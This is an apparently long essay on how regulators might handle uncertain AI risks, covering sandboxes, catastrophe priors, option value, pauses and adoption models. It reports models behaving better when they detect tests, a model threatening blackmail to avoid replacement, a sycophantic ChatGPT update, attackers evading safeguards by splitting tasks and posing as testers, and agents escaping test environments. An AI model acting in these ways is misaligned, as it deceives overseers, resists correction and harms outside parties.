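These gains are hypothetical, and there is little empirical research on how well sandboxes work. The EU's AI Act requires member states to have them, and the deadline is now August 2027. However, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) notes that companies in a sandbox remain liable for any harm they cause.

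### General-purpose models

A regulator assessing an AI tool that reads scans knows who will use it and can list most of what might go wrong. A general-purpose AI model, however, can write software, give medical advice or help plan a crime. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can list all the errors such a model might make and the harm each could cause, so his case for sandboxes applies to particular uses of these models but not to the models themselves. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) criticises the Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, on similar grounds. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, but that harm also depends on users and on the organisations that deploy the model.

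This criticism is weaker for dangers that depend mainly on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did not need a list of every user to decide this.

A small trial is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would use a model to cause a disaster, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. A trial also limits harm only while it lasts. If the developer then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them.

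Bengio and colleagues also report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. If harmful models behave better during tests, their average score moves closer to that of harmless ones. Suppose a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the regulator uses the cutoff of 0.4. If the average score of harmful models falls from 1 to 0.5 without the regulator noticing, the regulator will catch 54% of them instead of 73%.

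### The numbers nobody agrees on

The model requires a prior probability of harm, which can change the answer even if everyone agrees about the test and the costs. Kaivanto and Steel compare tuberculosis screening in the United States, where they put prevalence at 0.05%, with screening in Zambia's Lusaka province, where it was 0.87%. With the same test and costs, the best cutoff flags 1.6% of healthy people in the United States and 78% in Lusaka.

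Unlike tuberculosis, advanced AI has no past cases to count. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives figures of 0.38% for superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). These people do not all mean the same thing by a catastrophe, so the comparison is rough.

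The table applies their estimates to the poorer test, with a missed hazard 100 times as costly as a false alarm.

| Prior | Who gives roughly this figure | Cutoff | Restricted if harmful | Restricted if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun, whose own figure is lower | 5.1 | 0.002% | Almost never |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 1.5 | 32% | 7% |
| 2% | Median expert, slow progress | −0.2 | 89% | 58% |
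| 10% | Median expert, rapid progress | −1.9 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 99% | Yampolskiy | −8.7 | Almost always | Almost always |

*Why do Experts Disagree* surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Ignorance may have made them complacent, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject.

The model also works only if the worst case has a finite cost. If someone counts future generations among the losses and raises the cost ratio to 10,000, the agency restricts a harmless technology more than 99% of the time, even with the superforecasters' prior. Taleb would reject the calculation where ruin is possible. The model cannot settle this dispute because the disputed numbers are its inputs. Governments have not settled them either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable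 failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion.

When the evidence is ambiguous, a regulator can still check whether a measure makes sense on every credible estimate, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends. Suppose the 100-to-1 ratio describes a pause in AI development that would prevent the whole harm. A duty to report accidents might prevent only a tenth of the harm but cost a ten-thousandth as much. Its ratio would then be 100,000 to 1, so even with a prior of 0.01% the agency would impose it about 96% of the time. Someone close to LeCun's view and someone close to Yampolskiy's could therefore both support the reporting duty while disagreeing completely about the pause.

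## Does irreversibility favour waiting or moving?

A regulator who doubts a technology can often wait and decide later. Waiting is most attractive when adoption is irreversible, because a society that waits can still adopt the technology later. But delay also has irreversible effects.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A dam can flood a valley next year as easily as this year, but nobody can restore the valley afterwards. If people may learn in the meantime how much the valley matters to them, preserving it has an extra value, because they can act on what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that comes from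 delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

A hypothetical technology is harmless with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. It yields 10 in the first of two periods either way. In the second, it yields another 10 if it is harmless and loses 60 if it is harmful. A society that waits one period learns whether it is harmful.

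| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to withdraw | 0.8 × (10 + 10) + 0.2 × (10 − 60) | 6 |
| Wait, then adopt only if harmless | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw in time if harmful | 0.8 × (10 + 10) + 0.2 × 10 | 18 |

Waiting is worth 8, compared with 6 for adopting now. A cost-benefit analysis that compared adopting now only with never adopting would wrongly favour adoption, since 6 is more than nothing. All of the 8 is quasi-option value, because waiting would be worth nothing if the delay taught nobody anything. Adopting in the second period would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4, so the society would never adopt.

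In the example, waiting improves on irreversible adoption by 2, while a reliable way to withdraw improves on it by 12. An engineer who finds a way to recall a dangerous product may therefore do more good than a regulator who delays it, and the public gets the early benefits too.

Adopting a technology can be better than waiting even when adoption is irreversible. A harmless technology yields the same 10 in the second period whether society adopts it now or later, so the choice depends on whether the first period's benefit exceeds the expected loss from a harmful technology. Here waiting is better because the benefit is 10 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the first period's benefit were 13, adopting irreversibly would be worth 9, more than waiting. Adopting would also be better if the benefit stayed at 10 but the chance of harm were below one in six.

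Waiting also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If a delay has only some chance of revealing the truth, waiting in the example is worth 8 times that chance, so it beats adoption only if the chance is above 75%. If people can learn a technology's dangers only by using it, waiting is worth nothing. Someone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what research will happen during it and why that research is likely to produce an answer in time.

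The same reasoning applies to money. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how quasi-option value relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck found in business investment. A company may do best to delay building a factory even if it expects a profit. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, for instance when equipment has only one use. If a government makes every power station install special filters and the pollutant turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back. In such a case, option value is a reason to delay the precaution.

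### Small risks of ruin, taken repeatedly

In the two-period example, a large enough benefit outweighs the possible loss, but Taleb and his co-authors deny that any benefit can outweigh ruin. One of their arguments is that a gambler who keeps making bets that could cost him everything will eventually lose everything, even if each bet is very safe. If each action carries an independent one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin after n actions is 1 − 0.9999^n.

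| Number of actions | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

One could object that a society might take a one in 10,000 chance once, for a very good reason, without taking it repeatedly. Taleb and his co-authors answer that if one such risk is reasonable, the next one is too. This answer works well against officials who judge each risk separately, like those in Vredenburgh's example of successive AI releases, but less well against a government that sets a limit on the total risk and stops when it reaches it.

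The arithmetic also requires the risk to stay roughly constant. If each action were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin would stay below one in 5,000 however long the series went on. The risks must be independent too, which they aren't when the danger comes from uncertainty about a fixed fact. After the first atomic test did not ignite the atmosphere, a second bomb of the same kind posed almost no risk of doing so.

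For AI, this makes it important whether each new generation of models brings a new risk. If each one has new abilities that nobody fully understands, surviving earlier generations offers little reassurance, and the risks add up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) raises the more hopeful possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Developing it would be dangerous, but if it went well, it might put an end to many other dangers.

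The other argument for treating ruin differently is that its harm is infinite. Taleb and his co-authors measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how severe it is. Extinction lasts forever, so they treat it as an infinite harm, and even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit.

However, every option carries some risk of ruin. A society that rejects a technology still faces nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. If the potential losses are infinite on both sides, the calculation gives no answer, as with the strong principles in Kaivanto's model. A cautious society would then have to choose the option with the lower total chance of ruin, which might be the one that includes the new technology.

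Taleb and his co-authors answer the objection that "nothing is ever totally safe", which usually comes from people who point out that they cross the road every day. They reply that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They also think people can treat natural dangers as having practically no chance of ending life on Earth, because it has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This argument covers asteroids, at least over the next few centuries, but not nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years. For man-made dangers, Taleb and his co-authors would rather remove the source than add a new technology to control it, since the new technology may bring its own risk of ruin. That is sensible when removal is possible, but no government has found a way to rid the world of nuclear weapons.

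Much also depends on which technologies count as threats to the whole system. Taleb and his co-authors include genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident is limited and better understood. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially for about thirty years without ruin, but this doesn't rule out a small risk. Even if the chance of ruin were one in 1,000 each year, there would be a 97% chance of avoiding it for thirty years. A clean record doesn't rule out such a risk for anything else new that has spread around the world either, including the mobile phone. It therefore cannot show which technologies belong under the rule, so somebody has to describe a plausible way for the harm to spread.

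### What delay makes permanent

Taleb and his co-authors compare using modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Bostrom rejects the same comparison for superintelligence and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient might die in surgery, but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

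That number is an upper limit on the number of deaths a day's delay would cause. Even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, it would not save everyone, and if it is still years away, a delay now affects people who would die years from now. Bostrom has built a separate model to calculate how long a delay could be worthwhile. Even so, he is right that option value calculations must count deaths during a delay, which are irreversible too.

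Whether surgery or Russian roulette is the better comparison depends on whether we are considering individuals or humanity. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, but humanity could survive without one. Bostrom's paper considers the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Taleb and his co-authors care about the survival of the whole system and regard individual death as an unavoidable part of it. Individual death and extinction are both permanent, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

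A delay can also destroy the ability to build something. Skilled workers find other jobs, suppliers close and students choose different subjects. The decline of nuclear power in some countries is the usual example. Those countries could train engineers and build factories again, but it would take years and cost a lot.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

People call a change irreversible when it is physically impossible to undo, when undoing it would cost too much, or when it is politically entrenched, meaning the people who benefit from it can block any attempt to reverse it. In arguments about AI, people often switch between these senses.

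| Change | Main sense in which it is irreversible | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Death or human extinction | Physically impossible to undo | Nothing |
| Release of a model's weights | Too costly to undo, since nobody can find every copy | Limit access to the computers that run it |
| Economic dependence on AI | Too costly and politically entrenched | Withdraw slowly, while training people to take over |
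| Loss of control over AI | Anywhere from very costly to physically impossible | Depends on what the AI can prevent |
| Loss of an industry | Too costly to undo | Rebuild it over years |
| A pause that nobody ends | Politically entrenched | Repeal it |

Releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse, because once thousands of people have copies, no inspector could be sure of having found the last one. It is not physically irreversible in the way that a death is, since files are easy to delete. Governments might still prevent large-scale use, because running a powerful model for many users takes a lot of computing hardware, but that protection may weaken. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes control can produce more capable AI.

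Theft can also irreversibly take away the option to wait, even if nobody misuses the stolen model. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher interviewed by Patel (2026), wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing. The American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

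Economic dependence builds gradually. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can switch back to radiologists in the first year, when it still employs them. After fifteen years it may have none, and training one from the start of medical school takes more than a decade. By then the hospital will also have spent the savings on other things, so patients, staff and the company that sells the system will all resist the change. The option to withdraw therefore loses value each year, even if nobody decides to make the technology irreversible. Continuing to train some radiologists would preserve that option, at a cost.

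If an AI model escapes human control by copying itself to a few outside computers, engineers may be able to find and delete the copies. But if AI systems can stop people from switching them off or changing them, humans no longer have the choice that option value depends on. Christiano says that after such a loss "it would be hard for humanity to recover", which is weaker than saying recovery would be impossible. But even a small chance that it would be impossible makes loss of control a different kind of risk from dependence, where people can still change their minds, though with difficulty.

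### Could a pause become permanent?

Supporters of an AI pause argue, as opponents of flooding a valley do, that waiting leaves the option of going ahead later, while going ahead cannot be undone. This asymmetry holds only if the pause can end.

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026) that if AI development stopped, the risk of it not restarting for an extremely long time would be low. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also suspects that these people trust present society to make decisions more than they trust future societies.

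The comparison with fire works only if the danger is already obvious, which is part of the dispute. Her argument about memory is stronger. The published research would survive a halt, and many people would have a reason to restart.

Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He imagines a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps putting it off. People might likewise decide to wait a little longer each time the date for launching superintelligence arrives. This could happen even without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own good reasons to wait a few decades.

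The swimmer wants to swim and fails to, so the delay is a mistake by the swimmer's own standards. But a later generation that knows more about AI and still prefers to wait may be right, as Grace's point about future societies suggests. The strongest objection to its choice is that it may have ignored the interests of old and sick people.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so the risk of a permanent pause depends on who pauses and how. If a leading company slows down by itself, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the most effective pause but also the most likely to become permanent, because work could not continue anywhere else.

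In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI development would be hard to restart after a pause. On this account, AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and a pause would frighten them away, leaving only the steady improvement of computer chips to drive progress. This is plausible for the first few years, since investors who had lost money would be wary, but it suggests that a restart would be slow, not that it would never happen. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run would cost one-sixteenth as much after ten years, so trying again would require far less investment.

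Bostrom also mentions the opposite problem. If computing keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. Critics of a pause can reasonably fear either a permanent halt or a sudden leap, but the same conditions are unlikely to produce both.

In the two-period example, waiting was worth 8, assuming society would later adopt the technology if it proved harmless. With a 10% chance of a permanent halt, waiting is worth 7.2, still more than the 6 from adopting now. At 25%, the two options are worth the same. Grace would put the chance of a permanent halt far lower than that. A seventy-year-old who fears only a twenty-year halt may still put the chance at 25%, because twenty years could be the rest of their life.

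Some recent proposals for a pause would end it if cooperation failed. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one company that would resume training if others did not follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. A permanent halt is more likely if cooperation succeeds, since no competitor would then force a restart.

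Carlsmith wants governments to build "the brakes", meaning the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. This ability has option value even if nobody uses it. He distinguishes stopping development from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be difficult internationally, because inspectors may be unable to judge a system's safety without seeing algorithms that its owners want to keep secret. An agreement that covers only stopping would leave this problem to be solved later.

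Keeping options open also costs money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to spend now on ways to verify agreements, monitoring of computing power and plans for a crisis. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, so its strategy would preserve the option to move fast as well as to stop.

An expiry date is a less burdensome safeguard. If a pause ends unless governments vote to renew it, they can't prolong it by putting off a decision, as Bostrom's reluctant swimmer puts off getting in. The risk is then that governments fail to agree on a renewal while the AI is still unsafe. A government that fears loss of control more than a long halt should therefore make renewal easy, for example by requiring only a simple majority, while one that fears the halt more should require fresh evidence of danger each time.

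## Can a society learn a technology's dangers without using it?

Waiting has option value only if people learn something while they wait. They can discover some dangers in advance, as when toxicologists test a pesticide on animals before any farmer sprays it. Other dangers appear only when millions of people use a technology, and by then it may be hard to give up.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, a society can easily change it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could foresee smog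 or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology is also politically entrenched by the time its harms are apparent.

Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists more of his suggestions, such as keeping several technical options available and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. A region with fifty small power stations can replace a bad design more easily than a region that relies on a single large plant.

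Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have known how much to spend on monitoring the air. A less flexible approach may also be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy adds that ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car, then fairly new, much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. He therefore recommends that some, but not all, of the options under development be easy to correct. That seems right, although some safeguards are useful against almost any failure. For example, a company that keeps its old software running for a year after a change doesn't need to know what will go wrong with the new version.

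### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky also distrusted forecasts, but he was more optimistic about doing without them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. He and Adam Wildavsky explain in an article for Econlib that to anticipate a danger, people must know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it. It requires resources useful in many kinds of emergency, such as money, knowledge and good organisation.

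Wildavsky thought that small failures protect people from large ones. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) describes Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the most dangerous course.

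His other argument was that wealth makes people safer. The Econlib article reports that the American death rate fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. It also cites an estimate that a 15% pay rise reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. That would support Sunstein's point that costly safety rules can cause deaths.

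However, part of the decline came from anticipation. Typhoid deaths fell from 26.7 per 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the century to 0.2 in the late 1940s, largely because cities filtered and chlorinated their water. Wealth helped to pay for the waterworks, but officials built them to prevent disease. Short argues that government monitoring of public health deserves some of the credit for longer lives. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and notes that the people harmed by an error are often not those who benefit from the trial.

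Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and notice them in time. Wildavsky accepted the first condition. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) states that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Asbestos failed the second condition, since the cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié) models experiments that may lead to a catastrophe only after a delay, so a catastrophe may already be under way when everything still looks fine.

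A clean record is less reassuring when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the harm could appear at any time but takes 20 years on average. After five years without trouble, the chance that it is harmful has fallen only to about 16%.

### Does the prospect of better science justify caution?

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that a society expecting better evidence should be more careful until the evidence arrives only if people have certain preferences. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage grows with the total amount they consume over two periods. They compare two societies that face the same initial risk, only one of which will learn more about the damage before the second period.

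The prospect of better science has two opposite effects on how much of a possibly toxic product people should consume now. Better science will let them consume more later if the product proves safe and less if it proves toxic. They can therefore expect to be better off later, which gives them less reason to limit their consumption today. But their later exposure also becomes harder to predict, because it depends on what scientists find. That is a reason to consume less today, just as people save more when their future income becomes uncertain.

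The balance depends on two features of v, the function that gives the value people get from consumption. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them set something aside. Better science justifies more caution today only if

P > 2A

For the most common utility functions in economics, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ is a constant, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. A 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one when γ = 1, and worth more to the poor person when γ > 1.

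Statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory does not firmly support either side. In one of the simulations, with γ at 0.5, better information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4. If people also could not remove the toxic stock later, consumption fell to less than 2. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, better information increased present consumption.

The result concerns only the extra caution that comes from expecting to learn more. A society with a high γ may still have good reason to be cautious because it dislikes the risk itself. The result also applies better to a pollutant, whose damage grows steadily with the dose, than to a technology that might cause human extinction.

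### If knowledge comes with time

In Gollier's model, people receive the new evidence no matter how much they consume. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption about AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

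In the model's illustrative example, the technology has a 20% chance of having a flaw that would cause a disaster after an average of 20 years. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. The yearly damage would be one to five times the value of a sector's output, depending on the sector. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a flaw, even if nobody uses the technology.

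A sector should switch once the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. After 20 quiet years, for example, the chance of a flaw is 8.4%, so the chance that the disaster comes in the next year and traps a given sector is 8.4% × 5% × 50%, or about 1 in 475. This chance is small, but a trapped sector would suffer the damage indefinitely.

The table applies this rule to their figures. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

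| Years without a disaster | Chance of a flaw | Best share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should be gradual because sectors where the technology is less dangerous can start sooner, while the others wait for more evidence that it is safe. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, half the economy would be unable to switch back.

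The last two columns show that, surprisingly, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first few decades. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that its benefits lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of some years loses only a small part of them.

This second reason depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the value of future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4% a year, barely above the faster technology's growth rate. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology is worth 71 today at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one. At a discount rate of 8%, the figures would be about 19 and 24. With everything else unchanged, the best policy would then be to adopt the faster technology fully after about 17 years and the slower one after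 about 26. The paradox would disappear, and both technologies would spread sooner.

It also disappears if the damage is small enough for the technology to remain useful after a disaster. And the model treats society as a single household that lives forever, so it loses much less from a forty-year wait than someone who is already old would.

Companies would adopt the technology too early if they bore only part of the damage. In another of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company in the most dangerous sector bears slightly less than half of the damage. After 30 years of slower growth, about 92% of sectors would have switched to the technology, when the best share would be 29%.

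AI disinformation might damage democracy but be profitable for social media platforms, so these platforms would be among the first to adopt AI even though society would want them to be among the last. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected harm that its companies do not bear, would correct this. A single tax for all sectors would delay adoption but not change which sectors adopt first. Barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen would change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation when companies bear less than the full damage. They also find that combining a ban with a tax generally works better than either alone. Regulators would still need a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous before any disaster happened.

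### If knowledge comes from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about a technology's dangers arrives at the same pace whether every company uses the technology or none does. The economist Gans calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that people discover a harm by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made their assumption for simplicity, and suggest that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely.

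This example uses Gans's set-up, without discounting. A technology yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 30 in each. On average it loses 0.5 per period, so a society that could learn nothing would never adopt it. If it is harmful, using it everywhere in the first period would certainly reveal the harm, and using it in half the economy would have a 50% chance of revealing it.

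| Choice in the first period | Expected value if adoption is reversible | Expected value if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 6 | −1 |
| Adopt in 46% of the economy | 2.5 | 1 |
| Wait, while researchers are certain to find any harm | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait, while researchers have a 50% chance of finding any harm | 3 | 3 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |

If society can withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere is worth 6, even with a small expected loss in the first period. Waiting is better only if researchers have more than a 93% chance of finding the harm without public use. If adoption is irreversible, the best trial covers about 46% of the economy and is worth only 1, so waiting is better if researchers have more than about a 22% chance of doing so.

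Both models can therefore be right about different dangers. Laboratory tests work well when their conditions resemble real use, as they often do for building materials. Gans doubts that they can predict how people will change their behaviour. A test might show that AI makes it harder to assess students but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole society behaves.

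Discovering a harm also helps little if there is no alternative to switch to. Gans therefore favours public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, much as Collingridge advised keeping several options available. Gans cites nuclear power, where military criteria influenced the choice of reactor and later designs continued in the same direction.

### What AI tests have found and missed

Tests before release led developers to add safeguards against biological weapons, and have also revealed dangerous behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a test its model Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The scenario was fictional, so the company discovered this behaviour without a real person being blackmailed.

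Other problems became clear only in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in the usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

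This case fits Gans's model because people discovered the fault through use and the company could reverse the change. But it also shows a weakness of staged release, in which a developer offers a model to a few people first. Wider use produces better evidence only if somebody measures the right thing. The company measured whether early users liked the answers, which misled it because people often like flattery.

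Some faults take a long time to find. In August 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot's safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations.

Tests can also measure an ability without showing how people will exploit it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers got past the safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. The company already knew that its models could help with hacking, but it learned of this method from a real attack. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), an article that gives its authors' own views, says that people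 may know that AI can assist with certain cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

Tests can also cause harm. The article mentions recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The tests revealed reckless behaviour, as intended, but outsiders bore some of the risk. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the laboratory would need to be secure for testing to count as learning without use.

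Meanwhile, firms are adopting AI without waiting for the evidence. The OECD article reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, almost no sector should have switched so early. The comparison is loose, because a firm that uses AI to draft letters counts as an adopter but could easily stop, unlike a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

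The article describes a guide for policymakers, written by three researchers with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila, that would rely less on predicting each danger. It recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. A hospital that can still treat patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is an AI attack, a faulty update or a power cut. This approach is close to Wildavsky's idea of resilience, but he expected resilience to come mainly from markets and economic growth, while the guide recommends that governments build it deliberately. Resilience works best against failures that people can survive and study. There might be no second chance after a loss of control over AI, so developers would have to catch that danger beforehand through testing, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

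## How long a delay would be worth its cost in lives?

Testing and safety research take time, and people die of disease and old age in the meantime. Bostrom has calculated how long a wait for safer superintelligence could be worthwhile, counting only the interests of people alive today. His answer is often a few years and sometimes no wait at all. The results are very different in models that count future generations or benefits other than longer life.

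### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since people live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live 1,400 years on average.

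Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, 60 would replace 1,400 and the limit would fall to 33%.

The first limit is so high because a small chance of an enormous lifespan dominates the average. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy after the decision is 4% of 1,400, or 56 years. That is more than 40, although everyone would almost certainly die the same day. Bostrom does not recommend such a gamble. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

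### When to stop waiting

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). The risk of disaster, p, falls at a rate k as safety research advances. If k is 0.1, the risk is about 9.5% lower after a year.

Suppose society puts off the launch for one more year. (Strictly, the argument needs a very short time.) People gain a year of ordinary life before their 1,400 years begin. The risk also falls by k × p, which is worth k × p × 1,400 years to the average person. But a fraction m0 of people die during the year and miss the launch, which costs m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives

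m1 + kp = m0(1 − p)

so the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

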